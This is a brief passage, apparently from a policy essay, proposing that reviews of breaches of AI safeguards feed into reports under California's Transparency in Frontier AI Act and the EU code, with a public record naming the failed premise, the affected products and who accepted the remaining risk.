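A developer could use the review's findings in reports under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code, though the review would not replace existing legal duties. The public record could omit details of the attack but name the premise that failed, the products affected and the person who accepted any remaining risk. Over several years, outsiders could count the breaches and see how often companies strengthened their safeguards, which nobody outside the Pentagon can do for weapons.
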